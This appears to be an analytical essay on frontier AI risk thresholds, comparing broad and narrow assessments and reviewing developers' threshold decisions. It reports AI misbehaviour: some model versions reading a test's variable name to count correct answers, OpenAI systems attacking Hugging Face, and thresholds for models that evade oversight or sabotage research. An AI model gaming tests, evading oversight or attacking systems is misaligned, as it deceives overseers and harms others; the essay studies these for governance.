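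Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence through many small changes, without any single leap in what models can do. A developer could therefore test every model honestly and never find one that reached a capability threshold requiring action. Ordinary economic figures might not reveal the problem either, since output and even living standards could keep rising.

Assessors would therefore need different figures:

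- *Economy*: the share of national income that goes to AI, the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, and the amount of money they spend without supervision.
- *Culture*: how much widely read or watched material AI produces, and how many people have close relationships with AI systems.
- *Politics*: how complex laws have become, what part AI plays in courts, policy and security, and whether democratic procedures still affect outcomes.

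Statisticians could collect some of these figures with existing methods, but others are poor indicators. Laws became complicated long before AI, for example, and a longer tax code may reflect only lobbying. Kulveit and colleagues do not propose a threshold for any of the measures. They list the "key thresholds or tipping points" among the questions researchers still have to answer, and say that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

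Combining the figures into one score would not remove the difficulty. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale of human influence from 0 to 1, but only as conceptual shorthand. Anyone who applied it would first have to judge which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. A low score in a single year could also hardly establish permanent disempowerment, which requires that people have lost every realistic means of recovering their influence.

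In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for assuming that technology drives society in one direction. He argues that they include only feedback loops that make matters worse, and leave out the strikes, political movements and changes of mind that could slow or reverse the process. Conflict over AI might begin well before the technology is powerful enough to displace people, simply because they expect it to be.

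Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They ask whether people would notice and organise, and answer "Not necessarily", because companies that gain from automation can use their wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, and because AI may help governments stop protests before they grow. Kasirzadeh also mentions citizens who resist surveillance, though in her account this leads to more surveillance. Both discuss opposition but give it little chance of success. Jedlička is persuasive about the likelihood of the scenarios, but he gives little reason not to collect the figures, since people can organise earlier if they can see how fast their influence is shrinking.

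### Who decides which harms count

In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) take a human rights approach. They object to treating risk as an objective property of a model that experts discover by testing, because someone has to choose which harms to name and measure, and whoever writes a list of risks has a purpose and incentives. Companies' lists serve their own operational needs, but can also shape what the public and lawmakers consider an AI risk.

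Domino and Weedon's main example is the attack on Hugging Face. News coverage described a rogue agent, but the independent investigation found that several human decisions had contributed. Domino and Weedon argue that such stories draw attention to the model and its technical safeguards, and away from questions about accountability and what the companies owe to people AI is harming now.

Bioweapons are no less dangerous because OpenAI's staff chose to track them, so a defender of the short list could accept all this and still keep the list. But setting a minimum level of damage involves a judgement about whose losses matter. A threshold of $1 billion is easier to reach where property is expensive, so an attack that ruined a million poor households might fall below it while a day's disruption in a financial centre exceeded it.

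Considering human rights also changes what an assessor counts, starting with who was harmed. One way to find out is to examine incident records. A study presented by the Social Science Research Council used a language model to analyse 5,300 reports of 1,200 AI incidents and identified 1,513 harmed subjects. Harm was up to three times greater for some combinations of characteristics, such as being both young and female. Incident records are biased, however, because they contain only the harms that somebody reported.

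A violation of rights can have a single victim. If an automated system unlawfully denies one person a benefit, she is entitled to have the decision corrected and to be compensated. A single case is therefore a kind of threshold, but crossing it seldom leads to a decision about whether to release a model.

Human-rights institutions have also asked for limits that would apply to everyone. In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for agreed international red lines on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). A month later, the UN Human Rights Council adopted, without a vote, its first resolution on AI and human rights (Institute for Ethics in AI, *Towards a global AI human rights law?*). A red line would become an actionable threshold if governments also agreed how to detect a breach and how to respond. Domino and Weedon warn that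 red lines, too, can make a political choice look technical.

### Many causes and many developers

Supporters of narrow assessments reply that societal harms have too many causes for anyone to trace them to a model. Human-rights approaches face the same problem. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights lists the difficulty of identifying the cause of a harm among the weaknesses of existing protections.

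Narayanan and Kapoor propose estimating what a model adds to existing dangers. This worked in 2024 for open models, which anyone can download. Applying the framework they helped write showed little added risk from automated searches for software flaws, but substantial added risk from sexual images made without consent. The finding on software flaws is now a poor guide to frontier models, because OpenAI's Astra has since reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The method would not work for trust in elections, because there is no comparable country without AI to measure against.

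For harms of that kind, an assessor could measure the total instead of tracing the cause to one model. Kasirzadeh compares accumulating AI risks to greenhouse gases, where individually minor emissions add up to a dangerous total. Climate scientists can measure that total without knowing which factory caused which storm. But a limit on the total restrains a particular factory only after a government divides it among emitters, and nobody has worked out how to divide responsibility for lost trust among AI companies.

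Supporters of a short list also point out that no developer could prevent these harms alone, and advocates of broad assessment mostly agree. Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse to be outside the model. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) finds that a gradual loss of control has no single agent or defining event behind it, and assigns much of the work of addressing it to those who manage AI's place in society and ensure that people's basic needs are met. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that the process consists largely of local decisions to hand tasks to AI, many of them sensible for whoever makes them, and that humanity has no central authority that could reverse them.

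Kulveit and colleagues call for international coordination. They would require human oversight of critical decisions and tax the income that AI generates, but they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because companies and countries that evaded them would gain an advantage. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has a more modest plan, for the UK alone. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), its chair called for rules that cover the entire AI supply chain and a single regulator with the power to enforce them.

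If prevention depends on governments, as these answers imply, a threshold in one company's framework is the wrong tool for most societal effects. The company could still help, because it has records of how people use its model. Sharma and colleagues were able to examine 1.5 million conversations because Anthropic, which employed two of them, ran the service.

### Does an assessment of everything bind anyone?

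The remaining objection is that a very broad assessment doesn't commit a developer to any action. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a developer that chose to concentrate on a few catastrophic outcomes "rather than spreading efforts across a wide range of theoretical risks". A company with three thresholds can prepare a response to each, but a company that covers sixty topics without thresholds could discuss them all at length and release the model regardless of what it found.

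Kasirzadeh considers a version of this objection, that the accumulative model is too complex and unpredictable to be useful. She replies that its complexity is an advantage, because assessors who recognise the connections between harms can monitor the right places and notice early warnings. That is a good reason to study the connections, but it leaves open how serious a warning would have to be before anyone acted, and what they would do.

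Kasirzadeh's policy proposals answer the objection better. One option is to leave companies' safety frameworks in place and add others that cover a wider range of causes, so that a developer's threshold for cyberattacks would stay as precise as before. Another is to put the frameworks into law, so that someone other than the developer could require a response. For societal effects, whoever held this role would need the power to act on many companies at once. Kasirzadeh describes what her network of monitoring bodies would watch in much more detail than what it could order companies to do.

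## The case for analysing broadly and triggering narrowly

A third position uses broad and narrow assessment for different purposes. Assessors study a wide range of harms, including slow and indirect ones, and use what they learn to choose a few measurable capabilities and the level of each that should delay a release. Other bodies monitor the wider effects, which no test of a model alone could reveal. The EU's Code of Practice is structured similarly, with a short list of risks that every signatory must assess and a longer list to consider.

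The position combines two proposals. Researchers at Google DeepMind set out who should study what, and researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI explained how to calculate a threshold.

### Three levels of evaluation

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, divide safety evaluation into three levels, each of which takes in more of the model's surroundings. They illustrate the levels with misinformation:

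- *Capability*: what the model produces. Testers can count how often it states falsehoods.
- *Human interaction*: how the model affects the people who use it. Experiments can show whether users believe the falsehoods, which depends partly on who they are and how clearly the product labels its output.
- *Systemic impact*: what happens to society, the economy or the environment when many people use the model. Researchers can look for a loss of trust in shared media, which also depends on whether a country has good fact-checkers.

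Model developers are mainly responsible for assessment at the capability level. Companies that build applications on a model are best placed to study human interaction, because they can see how customers use the product. Governments and other outside groups are often best placed to study systemic impact, because they have specialist knowledge, public data and reasons to take a long view. Weidinger and colleagues add that everyone shares some responsibility at every level, and that the same company often builds both the model and the application.

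When they collected the evaluations they knew of in October 2023, most were at the capability level. The imbalance has lasted. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that, apart from basic red teaming, few evaluations involve representative numbers of people.

One reason to keep the levels separate is that their evidence becomes available at different times. Evaluating a technology earlier leaves more room to change it but provides less evidence. Developers can test a model's capabilities before release, when they can still hold it back. Most evidence about its effects on society becomes available only after release, when it can be used to correct the threshold for the next model.

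### Calculating a capability threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much harm it will tolerate. Analysts then build a risk model, which maps the paths from a capability to the harm, and set the capability threshold at the level where the estimated risk exceeds that limit.

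One advantage is that someone has to choose the tolerable risk before seeing how risky the model is. Another is that thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons can share a unit, such as expected deaths, so that one is not accidentally much stricter than the other. Developers have mostly skipped choosing a tolerable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored one developer zero on whether it states its risk tolerance in numbers, because its capability thresholds implied a tolerance but included neither a probability nor a severity.

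This example of the calculation uses invented numbers. Suppose a government will tolerate at most 10 extra expected deaths a year from biological attacks that a model makes possible. Analysts estimate two attempts a year, 1,000 deaths per successful attack, and a 0.1% chance that an attempt succeeds without the model.

- Expected deaths without the model: 2 × 0.001 × 1,000 = 2 a year.
- Most that the government will tolerate with the model: 2 + 10 = 12 a year.
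- Chance of success at that limit: 12 ÷ (2 × 1,000) = 0.006, or 0.6%.

The capability threshold falls where the model raises an attacker's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.6%. Ten extra expected deaths a year correspond to an average of one extra successful attack per century.

A trial would need thousands of teams to detect such a small change, so analysts divide the attack into stages. Suppose there are five, with chances of success of 20%, 50%, 10%, 20% and 50%, which multiply to 0.1%. The first stage is planning and the third is difficult laboratory work. A model that made planning certain to succeed would raise the overall chance only to 0.5%, which is below the threshold. If it also raised the chance of success in the laboratory stage from 10% to 12%, the overall chance would reach 0.6%. A developer that tested only planning could therefore never find that a model had crossed the threshold.

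Real tests have a similar gap. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) found that they mostly cover the stages that depend on information. The later, more practical stages have no agreed tests for AI. Multiplying the probabilities of the stages can also understate the danger, because an attacker who fails by one route may have another.

The limit of 10 deaths is the most debatable number in the example. According to Koessler and colleagues, regulators in other industries accept a yearly chance of between one in a million and one in 100 billion for an accident that kills 1,000 people. The invented limit allows an extra chance of one in 100. Even under the most lenient industrial limit, the capability threshold would be 0.10005%, so any help that a trial could detect would cross it. The comparison is rough, since an industrial limit may cover a single site and the invented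 limit covers the world. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate choice to set the limit, but point out that developers already set one implicitly whenever they release a model.

### The same calculation for job loss

The arithmetic is just as easy for a societal effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model could partly do the jobs of 10 million people, that employers would cut 3% of those jobs in a year without the model, and that a government will tolerate 100,000 extra losses. The model reaches the threshold if it raises the yearly job cuts from 3% to 4%, or from 300,000 to 400,000.

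The difficulty is in finding real values for the terms.

| Term | Biological attack | Job loss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | Attempts a year: a rough guess, informed by secret intelligence | Exposed jobs: employment statistics allow an estimate |
| Effect of the model on the chance of harm | Trials of some stages give partial evidence | No test before release predicts what employers will do |
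| Harm per case | Deaths per attack: uncertain by a factor of ten or more | Lost earnings: past layoffs allow an estimate |
| Baseline | Few past attacks to learn from | Cuts that would happen without this model but with its rivals on sale: nobody can observe them |
| Tolerable harm | Other industries offer precedents | A limit would have to weigh lost jobs against new jobs and lower prices |

For two of the five terms, the figures for job loss are better than those for biological attack. But without an estimate of the model's effect on employers, the developer cannot turn "4%" into a test score. The calculation also treats each lost job as a separate event, although dismissed workers spend less, which can put other people out of work.

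More elaborate methods solve only part of this problem. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of one event depends on others. These networks can include defences as well as attacks, but standard ones cannot directly represent feedback loops. Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harm and Kulveit and colleagues' account of lost influence both depend on such loops.

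Koessler and colleagues suggest that a risk threshold could cover only the direct effects of a model, which would leave out displaced workers. They also say that harms such as discrimination and societal disruption should not be neglected just because they are hard to measure, but that someone must first develop suitable metrics. Until then, the calculation can produce a threshold for job loss only in theory.

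### From test scores to real harm

Even for cyberattacks and weapons, test scores are weak evidence of harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, concludes that capabilities are "risk sources, not risks in themselves". Researchers run most tests in controlled, simplified conditions so that they can repeat them and compare models, but a risk model must account for how attackers will adapt to real defenders. Analysts often fill this gap with expert judgement, which Jackson and colleagues regard partly as compensation for poor tests.

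Ziosi and colleagues classify the link between capability tests and real-world effects as a problem without scientific consensus. Testers usually study one model in isolation, and may give it less computing power or worse tools than its users will have. The paper also raises a difficulty for the third position. Capability thresholds are poorly suited to risks that a model's performance does not reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights. Broad analysis may show that such a risk is serious without identifying a capability on which to set a trigger.

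Analysts also have little chance to check their risk models, because the catastrophes they model have not happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model against trials, such as those that measure how much AI helps novice hackers. A safety threshold needs an upper bound on risk, but they warn that many current estimates are effectively lower bounds, because analysts can model only some of the possible scenarios.

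Anterola and colleagues made a rare attempt at the whole calculation for cyberattacks. Their work builds on *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out six steps: choose scenarios, model them, estimate the harm without AI, find test scores that indicate the relevant ability, estimate what AI adds, and combine the results. Starting from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, they calculated that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion, far above their reference level of $1 billion.

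About 73% of the added harm came from phishing, email fraud and common malware. Most of these are small crimes that a severity floor of $1 billion per incident would exclude, so most of the damage in the broad calculation fell outside the catastrophes that narrow frameworks are written to prevent. The 73% figure is weak evidence, because it reflects how the researchers divided the $500 billion among types of attack. Under the same calculation, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them to stay below $1 billion.

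Yet Anterola and colleagues based their proposed threshold on a model's capability rather than on the dollar figures. Safeguards would begin when a model can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, under a fixed computing budget and often enough to rule out a success rate of zero. The first models to complete the attack, both released in April 2026, were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview, in three of ten at first and six of ten in a later evaluation. The researchers say this threshold would stand even if the harm estimates changed. They also proposed higher levels, which matter more now that OpenAI's Astra has met the company's Critical threshold.

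For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose any defensible threshold. Broad analysis has so far helped explain why a trigger matters and which safeguards should follow, but it did not determine the threshold in this attempt.

### Who watches the wider effects?

The broad analysis may end up being nobody's responsibility. Ziosi and colleagues name six groups for the task of collecting evidence about released models and comparing it with earlier risk estimates: developers, companies that deploy the models, risk experts from other industries, intergovernmental organisations, independent nonprofits and affected people. With so many groups responsible, each can wait for the others to act. Ziosi and colleagues describe current monitoring as largely voluntary and fragmented.

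The necessary knowledge is also scattered. In the biological example, the developer can test how much its model helps, but governments hold most of the intelligence about how many groups might attempt an attack, so neither can calculate the threshold well alone.

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop discussed several ways to divide the work. Some wanted developers to build the basic risk models and independent evaluators to challenge them. Others saw a precedent in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which combines the results of independent climate models. But the panel's need for consensus has exposed it to political pressure, and its reports have tended to understate the pace of warming. An equivalent body for AI would face pressure from developers as well as governments.

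*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more specific arrangement. One team writes detailed catastrophe scenarios, independent insurance underwriters estimate their probability and cost, and decision-makers receive a summary. The process then repeats, so that dangers nobody had imagined are gradually identified and estimated. The paper cites an American terrorism insurance programme that asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive bomb in Atlanta. This arrangement makes a specific group responsible for each task, and it would partly restore the search for unknown risks that OpenAI dropped from its framework. However, underwriters are used to pricing damaged buildings and interrupted business, and would have much less information for estimating the cost of lost trust in elections.

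### Can broad findings stop a release?

A body that monitors society may also lack any power over developers. Weidinger and colleagues insist that evaluation must have "real consequences" and reach decision-makers in time. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders could check whether a model had crossed their cyber threshold, but no existing body could enforce it across companies. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a developer that exceeds a risk threshold could have to notify its board or a regulator, who might have a veto.

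Broad findings can also change a narrow trigger. If intelligence agencies in the biological example discover four attempts a year instead of two, the threshold falls from 0.6% to 0.35%. A model that gives attackers a 0.5% chance of success is then over the limit, although the model itself has not changed. This works only if the developer has promised to recalculate the threshold when the evidence changes. Workshop participants generally agreed that new evidence, such as an unfamiliar type of attack, should prompt an update, and that updating on a fixed schedule was not enough.

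This works only where there is a trigger to adjust. If a labour ministry finds that AI is eliminating jobs faster than expected, it can extend unemployment benefits, but it has no capability threshold to lower. For such harms, the third position leaves developers almost as free as the narrow position does. Its advantage is that someone is responsible for looking for these harms, since governments can respond only to harms they notice.

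### Guesswork that looks like measurement

Most of the numbers behind the 0.6% threshold are guesses, despite its apparent precision. The threshold would be 5.1% if there were only one attempt every five years, and 0.15% if there were 20 a year. A developer whose model gives attackers a 0.5% chance of success could release it by assuming two attempts a year, but not by assuming four. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could choose assumptions that produce the estimate they want, with "an added veneer of plausibility". They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that separate assessors each judge one stage of an attack without estimating the total.

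Adding detail can make the problem worse. A risk model with five uncertain quantities has ten pairs that might be related, and one with ten has 45. Most current risk models treat the quantities as independent, although an AI model that improves at one stage of an attack has probably improved at others. Jackson and colleagues prefer several simple risk models to one elaborate model. If the simple models give different estimates of the total damage, but the same safeguard prevents the most damage in each, a developer can still act on the result.

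Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are uncertain. Their estimate of the cost of cybercrime ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so their estimate of the added harm ranges from about $14 billion to $136 billion. They also left out AI's benefits to defenders and guessed how much restricted access reduces harm. They therefore make only one strong claim, that public access to such a model would cause more than $1 billion in added harm, because it holds across the whole range.

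Thresholds written in words also depend on guesses. A developer that promises to act on "severe" risk has made assumptions about how many people will attempt an attack and how many would die, but critics cannot see those assumptions. If the developer publishes a calculation, critics can change one number and see how much the threshold changes.

That makes the calculation more useful for arguing about a threshold than for triggering a decision. Koessler and colleagues accept this, and recommend that risk estimates inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates are more reliable. However, they would allow a company to keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lax, if the capability has substantial benefits or the company has good reason to doubt the estimates. Unless the company publishes both the calculation and its reasons for setting it aside, outsiders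 cannot tell whether it used sound judgement or simply wanted to release the model.

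## Did capability thresholds change what developers did?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each reported models that reached one of their thresholds, or that they could not show to be below it. These are the main cases from May 2025 to September 2026:

| Date | Model | Threshold | Developer's finding | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Could not rule it out | Release with stronger safeguards |
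| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | High: biology and chemistry | Treated as reached, as a precaution | Release with stronger safeguards |
| August 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Alert: same four kinds of weapon | Alert reached; capability threshold ruled out only after further analysis | Release with precautionary safeguards |
| November 2025 | Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro | Alert: cyberattacks | Alert reached, capability threshold not reached | Release with continued safeguards |
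| February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | High: cybersecurity | Treated as reached, as a precaution | Release with stronger safeguards |
| August 2026 | OpenAI's Astra | Critical: cybersecurity | Could not rule it out on 7 August; confirmed by 1 September | Partial pause in development, then release with stronger safeguards |

Capability thresholds changed the safeguards that came with releases and delayed Astra's release, but the developers still released all six models. Astra is also the only one that its developer definitely judged to have reached a threshold.

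### Acting on doubt

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It requires ASL-3 safeguards for a model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this capability in its earlier models. When it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it could no longer rule it out, but it had not established that the model had the capability.

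Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway. They included classifiers, which are separate models that check conversations and block dangerous answers, and limits on outgoing data that make the model's weights harder to steal. Anthropic had named both the level and the response in advance, but eight days before the release it narrowed part of that response, the ASL-3 security standard, to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

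Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision. It treated ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser and other tools, as High in biology without definite evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI had described the safeguards it was preparing in June, as its models approached that threshold (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). In cybersecurity, it began to prepare before any model reached the High threshold. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported in December that the company was planning as though its new models could pose a High risk. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity the following February.

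OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with Astra, describes how OpenAI assessed whether the model had High capability in biology. OpenAI gave Astra four tests of laboratory knowledge, having set an indicative level for each based on how well human experts did.

| Test | Indicative level | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
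| Finding errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model trained to decline dangerous questions might otherwise seem ignorant. This changes the result of the third test, in which Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly and declined 16 more. With the adjustment, Astra was above the level on three of the four tests, and OpenAI took the precaution of treating it as High. OpenAI also said that two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative, and that laboratory studies with people could still change the conclusion.

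These tests measure quantities against levels fixed in advance, but they don't settle whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because there is no rule for how many tests it must pass. In practice, OpenAI and Anthropic acted when they no longer had enough evidence that a model was safe. This was sensible, because a missed danger could do far more harm than a false alarm.

The drawback is that a trigger of this kind works only once. Once the tests can't rule out danger from one model, they can't rule it out for more capable successors either, so the developer needs a higher threshold and harder tests. OpenAI has four tests for the Critical threshold in biology, and Astra scored below the indicative level on all of them. But OpenAI found it difficult to set the levels for the three newest tests, and relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. It is retiring an older test, partly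 because some versions of the model used the name of a variable in the test software to work out how many answers were correct.

### Anthropic's retreat from the pause

Anthropic ran into the same difficulty and rewrote its policy in February 2026, explaining that its thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low but did not establish that it was high. Laboratory studies could have provided more information, but they took so long that Anthropic had more capable models by the time the results arrived.

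In the new version, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry, and promises regular reports on the risks of its models. The main loss, described in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), is that Anthropic "dialed back" the language of its earlier agreement to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities.

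The revision made the policy weaker by the four tests. A pause is a specific action that outsiders can at least ask about, whereas a risk report can describe a serious danger without committing anyone to a response. Anthropic's explanation is still credible, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also had trouble deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. However, that uncertainty is a reason to improve the capability evaluations or to pause when in doubt, and it doesn't by itself justify a weaker promise. The better argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may fall behind less careful rivals.

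When OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, Anthropic did not follow. Anthropic said its safeguards prevent the kinds of misbehaviour that might make such a pause necessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### Google DeepMind's alerts

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets alert thresholds slightly below them. For cyberattacks, a model reaches the capability threshold if it helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes two sets of tests that the company used to judge this.

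The older set has 12 hard challenges, each of which tests one skill, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw. The earlier Gemini 2.5 models had solved six, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, which put it above the alert threshold. A challenge counts as solved if at least one attempt succeeds, and Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each. A model with only a 3% chance of success per attempt would therefore have about a 90% chance of getting credit. This makes the test very sensitive, which suits an alert. (Gemini 3 Pro also had better tools than its predecessors, so part of the improvement may be due to the test conditions.)

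Google DeepMind had expected these challenges to become too easy and had commissioned a harder set. Each of the 13 new challenges simulates a complete attack with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro finished none of them, and the company's experts concluded that the model was below the capability threshold.

That conclusion is reasonable, since a model that can't finish a simulated attack is unlikely to help much with a real one. But the report doesn't specify how many of the 13 simulated attacks a model would have to finish to reach the capability threshold, so if the next model finished four, outsiders could not tell whether Google DeepMind ought to act. The scoring also hides progress, because a model that completes every stage except the last still gets a zero, the same as one that fails immediately.

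The visible response was modest. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached the same alert, and Google DeepMind said it would "continue to deploy mitigations".

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the biological and chemical alert, and Google DeepMind at first could not rule out that the model had also reached the capability threshold. After further analysis, the company concluded that it had not. In September 2025 the company revised its framework to put more weight on the harm a model would be likely to cause and less on capability alone. Under the revised alert, the newer Gemini 3 Pro was below the level that Deep Think had reached.

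Gemini 3 Pro was not obviously less capable than Deep Think. It did better on some biology tests, and its score on virology problems was not significantly different. Google DeepMind had changed what the alert measured. There are good arguments for this change, since Koessler and colleagues also want thresholds to be based on estimates of harm. Expert testers found that Gemini 3 Pro mainly saved time and seldom offered much that wasn't already on the web. Google DeepMind also kept its safeguards in place. But it published no figure for the old alert or the new one, so outsiders cannot tell how far the level moved or whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the old level.

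Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows further changes of this kind. If a model reaches an alert but is still far from the capability threshold, and its risks remain acceptable, the company's response may include moving the alert. Staff may learn to ignore an alert that goes off too early. But when a developer can respond to an alert by raising it, the alert is actionable only if the developer also publishes the old level, the new level and the reason for the change.

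### Automated AI research as a substitute for wider risks

Google DeepMind also has thresholds for AI systems that do AI research. These are unusual because they partly stand in for effects on society that the company does not try to estimate. Google DeepMind gives four main ways in which automated research could lead to severe harm:

- *Misuse*: malicious groups could develop dangerous AI more easily.
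- *Dependence*: developers could come to rely on AI researchers that subtly sabotage their work.
- *Destabilisation*: large differences in access to automated research could upset relations between countries or concentrate economic power.
- *Speed*: AI could advance faster than people and institutions can respond.

Broad assessments try to include harms like destabilisation and speed. Google DeepMind considers all these scenarios too abstract, uncertain and new to estimate numerically, so it sets thresholds for two capabilities that would make them more likely. A model reaches the *acceleration* threshold if people have used it to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. It reaches the *automation* threshold if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

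Testers gave Gemini 3 Pro five research tasks that would each take a human engineer several hours, and its combined score was well below the alert threshold. The tasks cover only a small part of what AI researchers do, so a low score is good evidence that a model cannot yet speed up the field, but a high score would not prove that it could. The 2026 version of the framework therefore also allows Google to use information about its own rate of progress, which is more direct evidence but which outsiders have little access to.

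Google DeepMind chose a narrow trigger after a broad analysis, but its planned response has weaknesses. For a model that reaches the acceleration or automation threshold, it recommends much stronger protection against theft of the weights and requires an acceptable level of remaining risk before release or high-risk use inside the company. These measures address misuse and sabotage but do little about the concentration of economic power, because protecting the weights would keep the advantage with Google. Google DeepMind also does not require the safeguards on use to be in place before it develops the model further, whereas OpenAI requires safeguards for further development once a model reaches Critical.

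In April 2026 Google DeepMind also broadened its framework by adding lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. There are two so far. One covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other covers a model's ability to understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that it might undermine human control.

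The tracked level for evading oversight has almost the same definition as a threshold that Google DeepMind had previously called critical on an exploratory basis. Google DeepMind had no rule for deciding whether risk above the old threshold was acceptable, and now promises periodic assessments that include the model's use inside the company. But only the critical thresholds come with alerts and a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable). Google DeepMind does not say how many deaths or how much damage separates "significant" from "severe", so outsiders would find it hard to judge whether a risk belongs in the less demanding tier.

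### Astra: the threshold and the incident

Astra is the most important case because OpenAI paused some of its own work. It is also the hardest to interpret, because the finding about Astra came only weeks after other OpenAI systems attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI cited both when it explained the pause on 18 August.

Its statements from August and September make it possible to separate many of the actions:

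| Action | Cause, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Immediate pause in research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The incident |
| Stronger isolation of research systems | Mainly the incident, with stricter rules for Astra |
| Monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, use tools | Mainly the incident |
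| Monitoring of all other work in which Astra uses tools | The threshold |
| Pause in work on Astra that did not meet the stricter security rules | The threshold |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Both |
| Longer delay to the largest reinforcement learning run | Both |
| Limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities after release | The threshold |

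The monitoring rules help to separate the two causes. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High, not Critical, so the Critical threshold can't explain why OpenAI began to monitor models of that level more closely. But it extended monitoring to all of Astra's tool use as soon as it decided, on 7 August, that the model might be Critical. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

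OpenAI's accounts of the two-week pause differ in emphasis. In its August statement, OpenAI attributed the pause to both developments and to rapid progress in its research. It also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026), which described the pause as OpenAI's first in response to safety concerns. But two weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had paused training after the incident to make its systems more secure, and did not mention the threshold as a reason.

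The dates also suggest that the incident prompted the pause. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense on 18 August. If the two weeks were already over, the pause began no later than 4 August, before OpenAI had reached its conclusion about Astra. The threshold clearly led to the restrictions on Astra, but the widest pause in training might well have happened without it.

### Did OpenAI keep its promise to halt?

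If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Before the finding about Astra, Fortune (2026) reported that some AI safety experts thought OpenAI might already have passed its own red lines.

On 7 August, OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place. On 18 August, many tasks were still on hold, but some training and testing continued under the new rules. The largest training run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it released the model two days later.

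Whether this counts as a halt depends on how one reads the framework. OpenAI can argue that it had to stop only until it had specified the safeguards, after which any work that met them could continue. But it reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August and announced the new rules the next day. Either it already had most of the standard ready, it wrote the standard very quickly, or some development continued before the standard was complete. Only someone with access to the company's records could find out which.

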